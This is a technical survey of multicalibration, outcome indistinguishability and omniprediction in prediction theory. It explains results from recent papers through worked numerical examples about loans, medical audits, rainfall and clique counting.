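Making the random choices once and keeping them doesn't always work. Suppose half of all applicants have identical records and never repay, and the other half share a different record and always repay. A predictor gives the first kind a forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a forecast of 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, since a third of those with a forecast of 1/3 repay. But if the choices are fixed, all applicants of the same kind get the same forecast, and the calibration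 error is at least 1/6.

Fixed choices do little harm for rare inputs, because the errors average out over many of them. For very common inputs, the data show the true probability directly. For inputs in between, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each input's true probability, which narrows as the input appears more often. They allow only forecasts near this interval, so the random choice matters less for more common inputs.

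Other properties of the outcome can require more data. A hospital may want to predict the variance of a patient's length of stay as well as its mean. Predicting the variance alone can make multicalibration impossible. If one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two, the variance within each kind is 0, so calibration on each kind requires a prediction of 0. But if the two kinds are equally common, the variance among all patients with that prediction is 1/4. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds.

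In August 2026, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues proved in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that about ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ examples are necessary and sufficient for k ≥ 2 properties linked in this way. Predicting the mean, variance and skewness (a measure of asymmetry) takes about ε⁻⁵ examples, or 10¹⁰ for ε = 0.01. Predicting a quantile together with the average outcome beyond it takes about ε⁻⁴.

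### Multicalibration in practice

Ordinary training sometimes makes a predictor multicalibrated without further correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason. If a predictor has a calibration error on some group, a slightly larger network could correct it and lower the squared error. Such improvements can't continue indefinitely, so for most network sizes the best network has no large calibration error left. The argument assumes that training finds the best network of its size, which real training may not do.

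*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets. For simple neural networks trained on tabular data such as census and credit records, the algorithms did not improve calibration for the group with the worst calibration. They did help with larger image and language models, but needed careful tuning to avoid overfitting. Two older methods that adjust all predictions without considering groups sometimes worked nearly as well: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the predictions, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function.

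The choice between these older methods can greatly affect multicalibration error. In one comparison on US census survey data in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered the error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.41.

The largest reported deployment is at Meta. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier lack of interest in industry to three problems: users had to define the groups by hand, the algorithms were slow on large datasets, and they could make predictions worse. MCGrad needs only a list of features. It fits decision trees that can split on these features and on the current prediction, so the trees find combinations of a group and a range of predictions where the predictions are miscalibrated. It repeats the process with the corrected predictions until they stop improving on held-out data.

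Tax and colleagues report that Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. It beat Platt scaling in live tests on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of more than 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86% and log loss, a measure of accuracy, for 89%. These figures measure performance on the whole population, but MCGrad also reduced multicalibration error on public datasets.

Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later analysed why such methods work in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. If the tree-fitting in each round is accurate enough, the smallest multicalibration error reached on the training data within T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. For new data, their bound on the error is of order (p/n)^(1/6), where n is the number of examples and p is the number of functions available for corrections. With a million examples per function, this is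 still 0.1, before constants. The bound also assumes that these functions vary smoothly with the prediction, which ordinary decision trees don't. In the experiments, too many rounds led to overfitting, so training had to be stopped early.

All these methods need recorded outcomes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error from weak labels, which give only indirect or incomplete information about the outcome. On artificial data, the estimation error shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

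### Groups outside the class

Multicalibration guarantees approximately correct averages only for the groups in the class, at each prediction value that isn't exempt. Suppose young women and older men repay 60% of their loans, young men and older women repay 40%, and all four groups are the same size. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated for women, men, young people and older people, but it is wrong by 10 percentage points for every combination of age and sex.

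Adding the four combinations to the class would expose this error, but a larger class can still miss other errors. Hansen and colleagues point out that an imperfect predictor nearly always fails on some group, such as the people it got wrong. Recognizing its members may be as hard as making perfect predictions. In the hidden-rule example, the inputs with outcome 1 form such a group, but no permitted test can recognize them. Predictor A, which always gives 1/2, is therefore multicalibrated on every group that a permitted test can recognize.

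The class is also limited to distinctions that can be made from the recorded data. If a lender's records contain only each applicant's community, predicting the community's average repayment rate for everyone in it satisfies multicalibration, but creditworthy people in a poor community with a low average rate still can't get a loan.

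## Outcome indistinguishability, from 2020

Multicalibration checks average outcomes within groups, but a tester may also want to check other things, such as whether two groups fare equally well. In 2020 Dwork and colleagues replaced the groups with arbitrary distinguishers. Their condition, *outcome indistinguishability* (OI), holds if no distinguisher in a given class has an advantage above ε. How hard OI is to achieve depends heavily on how much of the predictor the distinguishers may see.

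### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a coin flip weighted by the program's estimate, and the board tries to tell which. There are four versions:

1. *No access*: the board sees only the file and the outcome.
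2. *Sample access*: it also sees the program's estimate for that patient.
3. *Oracle access*: it can also ask for the program's estimate for any other patient, such as one with the same file but a smaller tumour.
4. *Code access*: it can read the program itself.

The second level is stricter than the first. In the hidden-rule example, a predictor that always gives the opposite of the right answer passes at the first level but fails at the second, where a test can compare the predictions with the outcomes.

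Reading many files together gives the board only limited extra power to distinguish real cases from simulated ones. A hybrid argument like the one behind Yao's theorem converts a test that reads 100 files and has an advantage of 0.1 into a test that reads one file and has an advantage of at least 0.001. The single-file test fills the other 99 places with a mixture of real and simulated cases, so it needs some real files in advance and must be able to query the program.

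### Turning distinguishers into groups

The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy. Each group defines a distinguisher that outputs yes when the patient belongs to the group and survived. As in the wet-season example, the distinguisher's advantage is the group's share of the population multiplied by the error in the group's average prediction. If the smallest group makes up 5% of patients, then ε = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is small enough to ensure that every group's average prediction is accurate to within 0.1.

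Conversely, every distinguisher defines two groups, the patients for whom it would output yes if they survived and those for whom it would output yes if they died. For example, a distinguisher might output yes only for patients over 70 who survived and patients under 40 who died. Suppose the over-70s make up 30% of patients and their average prediction is off by 0.1, while the under-40s make up 10% and theirs is off by 0.2. The distinguisher's advantage is then at most 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.05. Deciding whether a patient belongs to one of these groups takes one run of the distinguisher, so efficient distinguishers give efficiently recognizable groups.

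The second level is equivalent to multicalibration by the same argument, except that each group now contains only the members who receive a particular prediction, so it can be very small. With ten prediction values and a permitted gap of 0.1, multicalibration covers any value that at least 1% of a group receives. If the group is 5% of the population, the members who receive that value can be as few as one patient in 2,000, and ε has to be 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 to guarantee the same accuracy.

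### Choosing the tests

If the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage equals the average distance between p and p*. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, argue that the largest advantage over a smaller class can be more useful than this average. Their example is a self-driving car that must recognize obstructions on the road. With limited data, the best available error rate may be 1%, and all of the errors might involve parked vehicles rather than leaves. A tester can demand high accuracy on large obstructions by choosing distinguishers that look for them. A predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 may then be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

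Fewer tests also require fewer examples. The original method needs about log(N)/ε⁴ examples for N distinguishers. Noarov and Roth reduced this to about log(N)/ε² for sample access, with a deterministic predictor. For a million distinguishers and ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from about 1.4 billion examples to 140,000, ignoring constants. The log(N)/ε² rate is consistent with the ε⁻³ rate for multicalibration, which adds up the absolute errors at about 1/ε prediction values. Bounding that sum takes a separate test for every combination of signs the errors might have, so log(N) is about 1/ε.

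### How large the predictor must be

Dwork and colleagues build their predictors with the same kind of corrections used to build the regularity lemma's stand-in. Whenever a distinguisher T still has an advantage above ε, they correct the predictor using T(x, 1) − T(x, 0). With their step size, this takes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 for ε = 0.1.

At the higher levels, the distinguishers query the current version of the predictor at each step, which avoids the circularity of querying a final predictor that doesn't exist yet. If that version fails, the correction still brings it closer to p*, and the same limit on the number of corrections applies.

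The size of each correction changes from level to level. At the first two levels, a correction adds two copies of a distinguisher to the circuit, so distinguishers of s gates lead to a predictor of order s/ε² gates. At the third level, a distinguisher may query the predictor on other patients, and every query needs its own copy of the current predictor. With q queries per distinguisher, each correction multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. At the fourth level, the distinguishers can grow with the length of the predictor's code, which they receive as input. If their size is a fixed power of that length, each correction raises the predictor's size to a fixed power. The last column below gives the resulting bounds for s = 1,000, q = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bound for code access is for the case where every correction squares the size.

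| Access | Sufficient size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or sample | O(s/ε²) | about 100,000 gates |
| Oracle | s × q^O(1/ε²) | about 5 × 10⁴⁶ gates |
| Code | doubly exponential in 1/ε² | a number with about 26 billion digits |

Here O(z) means at most a constant times z. None of these bounds depends on how complicated Nature is. The code-access bound drops sharply if the distinguishers' size grows more slowly than the code's. If it grows only as the square root of the code's size, a predictor of order s/ε⁴ gates is enough.

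### Forcing a predictor to compute

The huge bound for oracle access partly reflects the difficulty of the problem, not just a weakness of the construction. Dwork and colleagues show that fast testers that can query a predictor may force it to do computations far beyond what the testers can do themselves. Their proof uses *cliques*, sets of people in a social network who all know one another.

Counting large cliques seems to be very slow, but anyone who can count cliques of one size can easily count cliques of the next size up. The number of cliques of size j that contain a given person equals the number of cliques of size j − 1 among that person's acquaintances. Adding these numbers over everyone counts each clique of size j j times, so dividing the sum by j gives the total. For example, if four people all know one another, each has three acquaintances, who form three pairs. The number of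 triangles is 4 × 3 / 3 = 4.

Suppose each input is a network of n people together with a clique size from 1 to m, all equally likely, and the outcome depends on the number of cliques of that size. (The outcome is a single bit, the parity of a random subset of the count's binary digits, but it is simpler to think of it as the whole count.) There is one test for each clique size:

1. The first test counts the cliques of size 1 itself and outputs yes if the outcome is correct. On real data for this size it always outputs yes, so a predictor can pass only if it is right on nearly all such inputs.
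2. The second test has to check a count of cliques of size 2. It asks the predictor for the number of cliques of size 1 among each person's acquaintances, adds the n answers, divides by 2 and compares the result with the outcome.
3. The third test checks counts for size 3 by asking the predictor about size 2, and so on up to size m.

The predictor may still be wrong on a few inputs, and a test's queries might hit them. A method by Goldreich and Rothblum corrects these errors by replacing each query with several queries about random-looking networks. The answers together determine the count, even if some are wrong. The method tolerates errors on about 6% of the networks. A predictor that passes the test for a given size is wrong on less than 6% of networks of that size, so errors don't build up from one size to the next.

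A predictor that passes all m tests must therefore be right on nearly all networks at the largest clique size. The same correction turns the predictor into a program that counts cliques of that size in any network. Since each size accounts for only 1/m of the inputs, ε has to be as small as 1/(100m).

A predictor that is right only about smaller cliques still fails. Suppose m is 30 and the predictor is right about cliques of up to ten people but gives 1/2 for all larger ones. The test for size 11 then receives correct answers about size 10. On inputs of size 11, it outputs yes every time on real data and half the time on simulated data. Its overall advantage is 1/30 × 1/2 = 1/60, well above the permitted 1/3,000.

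Each test takes about n³ steps. If the fastest known ways of counting cliques are close to the best possible, a predictor that passes all the tests for m = 30 needs at least about n²⁰ steps. For networks of 1,000 people, that is 10⁹ steps for a test and 10⁶⁰ for the predictor. If the testers could see only the prediction for each sampled case, a predictor of about 10¹⁶ gates could pass every test of that size, by the bound in the previous section.

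A second result involves the class PSPACE, as did one of Fortnow and Vohra's forecast tests. Assuming only that randomized polynomial-time programs can't solve every problem in PSPACE, some set of polynomial-time distinguishers defeats every polynomial-time predictor. However, ε has to shrink as the inputs grow, and Nature's rule takes more than polynomial time to compute.

In the clique example, a pass is strong evidence that the predictor can do something its testers can't do alone. This evidence depends on Nature supplying a series of problems in which the answers to easier ones help to check the harder ones. The hidden-rule example has no such series. Predictor A answers 1/2 to every query, which doesn't help the testers, and it still passes.

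### What auditors should be allowed to see

Some US courts use software-generated risk scores when making decisions about defendants. Based on the clique result, Dwork and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to query this software. With the same computing power, auditors can run much stronger tests this way than they could with only a record of past predictions.

The timing of the queries matters. Suppose the auditors may query the software as much as they like, but must then write a short summary and give up access before they see the cases they will judge. Any test that uses such a summary is equivalent to a sample-access test with the same summary built in, so a predictor that passes all sample-access circuits of a given size also passes these tests. In the clique example, by contrast, the testers needed to choose their queries after seeing the network.

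The proof uses an artificial population of network puzzles, and it does not show how much query access would add to an audit of a real risk score. Query access never makes an audit weaker, though, because the auditor can ignore it.

### Distinguishers and pass/fail tests

Papers on pseudorandomness often use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably. Dwork and colleagues warn against reading a distinguisher's "yes" as a good mark, and they also point out that the two make different comparisons. A pass/fail forecast test is useful only if truthful forecasters pass it whatever Nature does, so a forecaster has to do only as well as a truthful forecaster would under the Nature that is worst for the test. A distinguisher instead compares the predictor with the actual Nature.

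For instance, a distinguisher might estimate how often two groups have outcome 1 and output no with a probability equal to the difference. If Nature gives both groups a rate of 50%, the distinguisher outputs yes nearly every time on real data. It outputs yes only about 60% of the time on outcomes drawn from a predictor that gives the groups 70% and 30%, so it detects a gap between the groups that is absent from the real data. It would be unfair as a pass/fail test, because it would reject a truthful forecaster 40% of the time if the true rates were 70% and 30%.

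Dwork and colleagues examine a version of the direct requirement that p be close to p*, called *prediction indistinguishability*. The test receives an input, its real outcome and a probability, and has to distinguish whether the probability is p*(x) or p(x). One simple test makes this too demanding. It outputs no with probability |y − p|, the gap between the outcome and the probability it is given. If p* is always 0 or 1, the test always outputs yes when given the true probabilities, so its advantage equals the average distance between p and p*. For predictor A under the hidden rule, the advantage is 1/2. If a pseudorandom function determines the outcomes, no efficient predictor that lacks the key can pass.

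Nobody could carry out this comparison in practice, because it needs the true probabilities.

The two kinds of indistinguishability are almost equivalent for tests that each truthful forecaster fails with probability at most ε, since a predictor that satisfies either kind to within ε satisfies the other to within 3ε. The test based on |y − p| doesn't meet this condition, because a truthful forecaster of coin flips passes it only half the time. So tests that meet the condition can't require a predictor to be close to p*.

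### Two readings of a pass

Dwork and colleagues read their results in two ways. On the first reading, an OI predictor is a scientific hypothesis that has survived every permitted attempt to refute it by observation. Even a sceptic who has its full code and all the past data can't show it is wrong. On the second reading, the results give a way to learn an "incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

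Predictor A fits both descriptions. Its code only returns 1/2, and a tester who reads that code still cannot refute the predictor, even though all its predictions are wrong. Dwork and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where a simple deterministic generator stands in for true randomness, whereas here a simple random model stands in for deterministic laws that may be very complicated.

The second reading matters more when somebody outside the test class relies on the predictor. Passing the tests doesn't protect a user who has more computing power, a secret key or better records than the testers had. A user who can do no more than the testers couldn't detect the difference between p and p* in the outcomes.

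### When the records improve

A predictor can also fail later because the testers learn more about each case. A person's genome identifies them almost uniquely, but it doesn't contain the information needed to predict whether they will repay a loan. With such records, even very powerful distinguishers might find nothing wrong with a predictor that is far from p*, though a human may easily be able to get better records.

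Suppose a survival program gives every patient a 50% chance of survival, and nothing in the files predicts who survives. The hospital then introduces a blood test. Half of the patients test positive, and 80% of them survive, while only 20% of the others do. The distinguisher "positive and survived" now outputs yes on 40% of real cases and 25% of simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.15, so the program, which passed at ε = 0.1 before the blood test was introduced, now fails.

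When new information becomes available, the designers can keep the old predictor, add the information to its inputs and the new tests to the class, and continue making corrections. Every correction still reduces the squared distance to p*, whichever records it uses, so the limit of 33 corrections for ε = 0.1 includes those made after the records improve. New information can therefore overturn a pass at this tolerance at most 33 times, although nobody can tell from the existing records whether it will happen again.

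### Beyond yes/no outcomes

*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended OI to outcomes such as the length of a hospital stay or the amount of rainfall. The predictor now gives each input a whole probability distribution, and the simulated outcome is a draw from it. Fully describing a distribution over real numbers may take infinitely many parameters, so one version lets the distinguishers use only a fixed list of statistics, such as the mean and the average square.

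Other work extends OI to sequential forecasts, where Nature may choose each case in response to earlier forecasts, so there is no fixed population to sample from. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), which studies link prediction in changing networks, averages each distinguisher's output over the whole sequence. For every distinguisher, the average on the actual outcomes must approach the average on outcomes drawn from the forecasts.

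*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) combines the two extensions. Its method handles outcomes that are one of several categories, a real number or a list of numbers, and it is the first to do so efficiently for infinite classes of tests. After T rounds, the gap between a test's two averages is at most a constant divided by √T. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size even if the outcomes were drawn from the forecasts.

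The method is a form of defensive forecasting. With yes/no outcomes, the forecaster needs a single probability at which a bettor can't gain, and a binary search finds it. When the forecast is a list of numbers, finding a forecast with this property can be intractable. Farina and Perdomo instead draw the forecast at random from a distribution under which the bettor gains almost nothing on average, and a recent algorithm finds such a distribution quickly. The computing time per round grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds so far.

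One of their examples predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each test scores every possible next token using features of the preceding text, and the average score must be nearly the same for real and simulated tokens. With features and weights of size 1, the gap after a million tokens is at most 0.004. How hard the tests are to pass depends on the features. If the only feature is the previous token, a table of how often each token follows another is enough to pass, although text generated from such a table is mostly nonsense.

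Another example predicts daily rainfall in all 50 US states together. The tests check three things:

- whether the average forecast for each state is right, even when weighted by features such as the season
- whether the forecasts capture how rainfall in pairs of states goes together, as when a storm that hits Massachusetts also hits Rhode Island
- whether the errors are unrelated to the forecast averages themselves.

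The guarantee takes a long time to become useful in this example. Rainfall is measured in units that limit the Euclidean norm of the 50 numbers to 1, so if it rains equally everywhere, each state gets at most about 0.14. With features and weights of norm 1, the guarantee still permits an error of about 0.07 after 10,000 days, or 27 years.

A forecast that passes these tests can also be visibly wrong. Each day's forecast is a distribution over only 51 possible rainfall patterns for the whole country. Someone with the list could check whether the day's rain exactly matched one of the 51. This test would have an advantage close to 1, because simulated rain always matches and real rain almost never would. The permitted tests use only the averages and the pairwise products, so they can't check this.

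## Guarantees for decisions, 2021 to 2026

A tester may care more about making good decisions with a predictor than about finding its errors. One forecast often informs several decisions. An estimate of whether a patient has an infectious disease bears on whether they should go for a walk and on whether they should work in a nursing home, where a mistake does far more harm. Machine learning practitioners usually train a separate predictor for each loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked instead for one predictor that serves them all, including loss functions unknown at training time.

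### Omniprediction

A *loss function* ℓ(y, t) measures how bad action t is when the outcome is y. In the umbrella example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 0.9 for being without one in the rain, and 0 otherwise. Someone who treats the forecast p(x) as the true probability takes the action k(p(x)) that minimizes expected loss. In the example, they carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more.

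The alternative is a *rule* c that picks an action directly from the input, such as "carry an umbrella in the wet season". A predictor is an *omnipredictor* for a family of losses and a class of rules if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule c in the class,

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

The observer may pick the best rule for each loss, but p is the same for every loss. This guarantee is the closest formal version of the claim that an observer has no better rule than acting on the forecasts. It covers only rules in the class, which read the input but not the forecast.

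A calibrated forecast can still lead to worse decisions than a simple rule. Suppose being caught in the rain without an umbrella loses 0.9 and carrying one on a dry day loses 0.1, so carrying one is better only when the chance of rain is above 10%. Half of all days fall in the wet season, when it rains on 16% of days, and it never rains in the other half. A constant forecast of 8% is calibrated, but someone who acts on it never carries an umbrella and loses an average of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 a day. Carrying an umbrella only in the wet season loses an average of 1/2 × 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.042 a day.

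### Why multicalibration is enough

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proved that multicalibration implies omniprediction for losses that are convex and don't change too steeply with the action. A loss is convex if the average of two actions never costs more than the average of their costs. Consider all the loan applicants with a forecast of 70%, and any rule c whose actions are numbers:

1. Replace the rule's actions for the applicants who repaid with their average, and do the same for those who didn't repay. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the total.
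2. Multicalibration implies that c's actions are uncorrelated with repayment among these applicants, so the two averages are equal. The rule therefore does no better than a single action for all of them.
3. Since 70% of them repay, the best single action is k(0.7), which is what someone acting on the forecast does anyway.

For example, let the loss be squared error, and let c predict 90% for half of these applicants and 50% for the other half. If 70% repay in both halves, c's mean squared error is 0.25. Predicting 70% for everyone lowers it to 0.21.

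If the absolute covariance between rule and outcome, averaged across the forecast values, is at most α, and the loss changes by at most B per unit of action, then the excess loss is at most 2αB. With α = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss from acting on the forecasts is at most 0.02 higher than the loss from the best rule.

Guesses based on a multicalibrated predictor can also be much more accurate than the best rule in the class it is compared with. Suppose applicants have two yes/no attributes, and all four combinations are equally common. Applicants with only the second attribute always repay, those with neither never do, and those with the first repay 2% of the time. The best rule that reads one attribute is wrong about 25% of applicants. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the two attributes has to separate the applicants with only the second one from everyone else, so guesses based on its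 forecasts are wrong about only 1%.

The result doesn't extend to rules that apply a cut-off to members of the class. For example, three fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if the number of heads is even and 0 otherwise. A constant forecast of 1/2 is multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the coins, since no single coin gives information about the outcome. Yet the rule "guess 1 if there are at least two heads" is right in six of the eight cases, while a guess based only on the constant forecast can be right in no more than four. The same example shows that the result fails for non-convex losses.

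### Loss outcome indistinguishability

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct route, through simulated outcomes. If the outcomes really came from p, its forecasts would be the true probabilities, and no rule could beat acting on them. It is therefore enough that the comparison with each rule comes out the same on real outcomes. The distinguisher for a loss ℓ and a rule c outputs the rule's extra loss:

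u(x, y) = ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p(x))).

A predictor satisfies *loss OI* if, for every loss and rule, the average of u on real data is within ε of its average on simulated data. The average on simulated data is never negative, so the average on real data is at least −ε, which is the omniprediction guarantee.

Loss OI follows from two simpler conditions. *Decision OI* requires the loss from acting on the forecasts to be about the same on real and simulated outcomes. *Hypothesis OI* requires this of the loss from following each rule in the class. The constant forecast of 8% satisfies only decision OI:

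| Way of deciding | Loss on real days | Loss on simulated days |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the forecast (never carry) | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Carry in the wet season | 0.042 | 0.082 |

On simulated days, acting on the forecast beats the rule by 0.010. On real days it loses by 0.030.

To turn these conditions into familiar ones, let ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), which is how much more action t costs if the outcome is yes. For the umbrella, ∂ℓ is −0.1 for carrying it and 0.9 for going without. However someone chooses the actions t, their real loss minus their simulated loss is

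E[(y − p(x)) × ∂ℓ(t)].

For the wet-season rule, this gives 1/2 × 0.08 × (−0.1) + 1/2 × (−0.08) × 0.9 = −0.04, as in the table. The formula measures a weighted calibration error when t depends only on the forecast, and multiaccuracy error for the test ∂ℓ(c(x)) when t is c(x). Calibration and multiaccuracy for these tests therefore together give loss OI.

This requirement is harder to meet for some losses than for others. If every rule chooses between two actions, ∂ℓ(c(x)) takes only two values, and ordinary calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for every bounded loss. It is also enough for the standard forms of the losses used in linear and logistic regression, for which ∂ℓ(t) = −t. But for the fourth power of the error, the tests involve cubes of the rules. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor that violates loss OI for this loss by 4/9. Because the loss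 is convex, the predictor is still an omnipredictor, so loss OI is strictly stronger than omniprediction.

Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes much less computation than multicalibration. If each call to the weak agnostic learner finds a correlation of at least σ, the best bounds in the 2022 paper are of order 1/σ² calls for calibrated multiaccuracy and 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration with error α. When σ and α are both 0.1, that is about a hundred calls compared with a million, ignoring constants. Omniprediction also needs less data than multicalibration. For a class of fixed complexity, Noarov and Roth achieve it with about ε⁻² examples, compared with ε⁻³ for multicalibration.

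Similar guarantees hold when forecasts are made one at a time, without a fixed population. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) cites recent algorithms that keep the total excess loss over T rounds to about √(T × log(NM)) for N rules and M arbitrary bounded losses. For 10,000 rounds, 1,000 rules and 1,000 losses, the excess is about 0.04 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

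### Guessing yes or no

In the simplest decision, the action is a guess at the outcome. The *correlation* of a yes/no rule with the outcomes is the share of its guesses that are right minus the share that are wrong, so a rule that is right 75% of the time has a correlation of 1/2. The example with two groups of borrowers showed that multiaccurate forecasts can be useless for guessing even when the class contains a rule that is right that often. Casacuberta and colleagues show in their work on global calibration that this failure is common. If there are pseudorandom functions that no test in the class can distinguish from chance, a multiaccurate predictor can have almost no correlation with the outcomes even when some rule in the class has a high correlation with them.

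They also prove that 1/2 is the exact threshold. To see why, suppose some rule is right on 90% of cases, a correlation of 0.8, and p outputs only 0 or 1. Multiaccuracy makes the rule's correlation with p equal to its correlation with the outcomes, so the rule also agrees with p on 90% of cases. Then p and the outcomes can differ on at most 10% + 10% = 20% of cases, so p is right at least 80% of the time. For a rule that is right 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.5, the same argument guarantees only 50%, no better than a coin flip. In general, if the best correlation in the class is α, the predictor's correlation is at least 2α − 1.

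If the predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, guesses based on its forecasts are at least as accurate as the best rule in the class, as shown earlier. In this example, they would be right at least 90% of the time.

### Good decisions with a wrong average

Most known methods of building omnipredictors use some form of calibration or multiaccuracy. In October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that omniprediction requires neither. It doesn't even require the average forecast to match the overall rate of yes outcomes.

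The proof starts with an omnipredictor q. Let r be any predictor whose forecast lies between q(x) and p*(x) on every input x. Then r is also an omnipredictor, because moving a forecast towards the true probability, without passing it, never makes the resulting decision worse. To see this, suppose q < r < p* on some input, and let a and b be the best actions for the forecasts q and r. The expected loss of a minus that of b is a linear function of the probability of yes. It is at most 0 at q, where a is best, and at least 0 at r, where b is best. Because the function is linear, it can't decrease between r and p*, so b is at least as good as a at the true probability. The case q > r > p* works the same way.

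In the hidden-rule example, predictor A always gives 1/2 and predictor B is always right. A is multicalibrated for the permitted rules, so it is an omnipredictor for them and for convex losses. Let predictor R give 1 where the outcome is 1, and 1/2 everywhere else. R lies between A and B on every input, so it is an omnipredictor as well. Its mean squared error is 0.125, while no permitted rule gets noticeably below 0.25. But R's average forecast is 0.75 and only half of the outcomes are 1, so the distinguisher that outputs yes whenever the outcome is 1 has an advantage of 0.25 against R without reading the input.

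A predictor can therefore outperform every rule in a class and still fail the simplest test in it. The contrast is sharper if R gives 0.49 instead of 1/2. Guessing yes whenever R's forecast is above 1/2 is then always right, while no permitted rule is right noticeably more than half the time. Yet the average forecast is 0.745. Detecting this error shows that R could be better, but it does not provide a permitted rule that is better than R.

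The paper's explicit example, in which the outcome is the parity of k bits and each rule reads a single bit, needs no cryptographic assumption. More generally, whenever a class can't predict some yes/no function, there is an omnipredictor for the class whose average is off by at least 1/4. Computing that predictor is essentially as hard as computing the function, so it needs more power than the rules have, or information they lack.

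An observer who can read R's forecasts, however, can turn R into B by lowering every 1/2 to 0. *Swap omniprediction* accounts for such observers by letting them choose a different loss and rule for each forecast value. R does not satisfy it, because the rule "always 0" makes no errors on the cases where R forecasts 1/2. According to *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, earlier work by Gopalan, Kim and Reingold showed that this stronger condition is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

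Loss OI also rules out R. The October paper proves that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy if the class contains every constant rule and the loss has a *neutral action*, meaning one whose loss is the same for every outcome. Under squared error, forecasting 1/2 is neutral because its loss is always 0.25. The umbrella loss has no neutral action, but adding 0.1 to the loss of both actions on rainy days creates one. Carrying the umbrella then has a loss of 0.1 in any weather, and going without has a loss of 1 in the rain. Because the addition is the same for both actions, it doesn't change any decision or any comparison between rules.

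The rule "always carry" loses 0.1 on both real and simulated days, so when we compare it with acting on the forecasts, any difference between the real and simulated results comes from acting on the forecasts. Loss OI limits this difference to ε, which gives decision OI. Any other rule's loss is the loss from acting on the forecasts plus the rule's extra loss over that. Each part changes by at most ε between real and simulated days, which gives hypothesis OI with an error of at most 2ε. For the rule "never carry", this requires the average forecast over all days to be nearly right, which R's is not.

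The difference matters to someone who wants to know what loss their decisions will incur. If R forecasts rain, its user always carries an umbrella. Based on the forecasts, they expect to lose 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 a day under the original loss, but they actually lose 0.05. No permitted rule does noticeably better, so the decision is sound even though the expected loss is only half the actual loss.

Omniprediction is a weaker requirement than loss OI, so simpler predictors may achieve it. A *single-index model* adds up weighted features of the input and converts the total into a probability with a function that never decreases. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues showed that such models can't achieve calibrated multiaccuracy in general. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, November 2026) proved that one such model is enough for exact omniprediction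 over a broad family of regression losses, if the actions are bounded and the data distribution is known. Earlier work had combined about 1/ε² such models.

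## New hardness results from multicalibration, 2023 to 2026

Multiaccuracy, the condition in the regularity lemma, is enough to prove the hardcore lemma and the dense model theorem. Starting in 2023, researchers used multicalibration, a stricter condition, to strengthen both theorems. Related work showed that a predictor can pass tests much larger than itself.

### A hardcore set in every piece

The original hardcore lemma assumes that every function in some class gets a rule wrong on at least a share δ of the inputs, and gives one hardcore set. Casacuberta and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2024 work on multicalibration. For any yes/no rule, they take a predictor multicalibrated for the class and sort the inputs into *pieces*, one for each prediction value. Each piece has its own hardcore set, whose size is twice the number of inputs in that piece that have the rarer outcome.

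Suppose a multicalibrated predictor gives 1,000 loan applicants one of three forecasts:

| Forecast | Applicants | Repaid | Did not repay | Size of hardcore set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 440 | 400 |

In the 95% piece, the hardcore set consists of the 20 people who didn't repay and a random 20 of the 380 who did. Suppose a function in the class guesses "won't repay" for 100 of the 400 applicants in this piece. By multicalibration, about 95 of those 100 people repaid and about 5 did not. The function therefore guesses "won't repay" for about 25% of each group, those who repaid and those who didn't. On the hardcore set, it guesses correctly for about 5 of the 20 who didn't repay and about 15 of the 20 who did, which is half of the 40.

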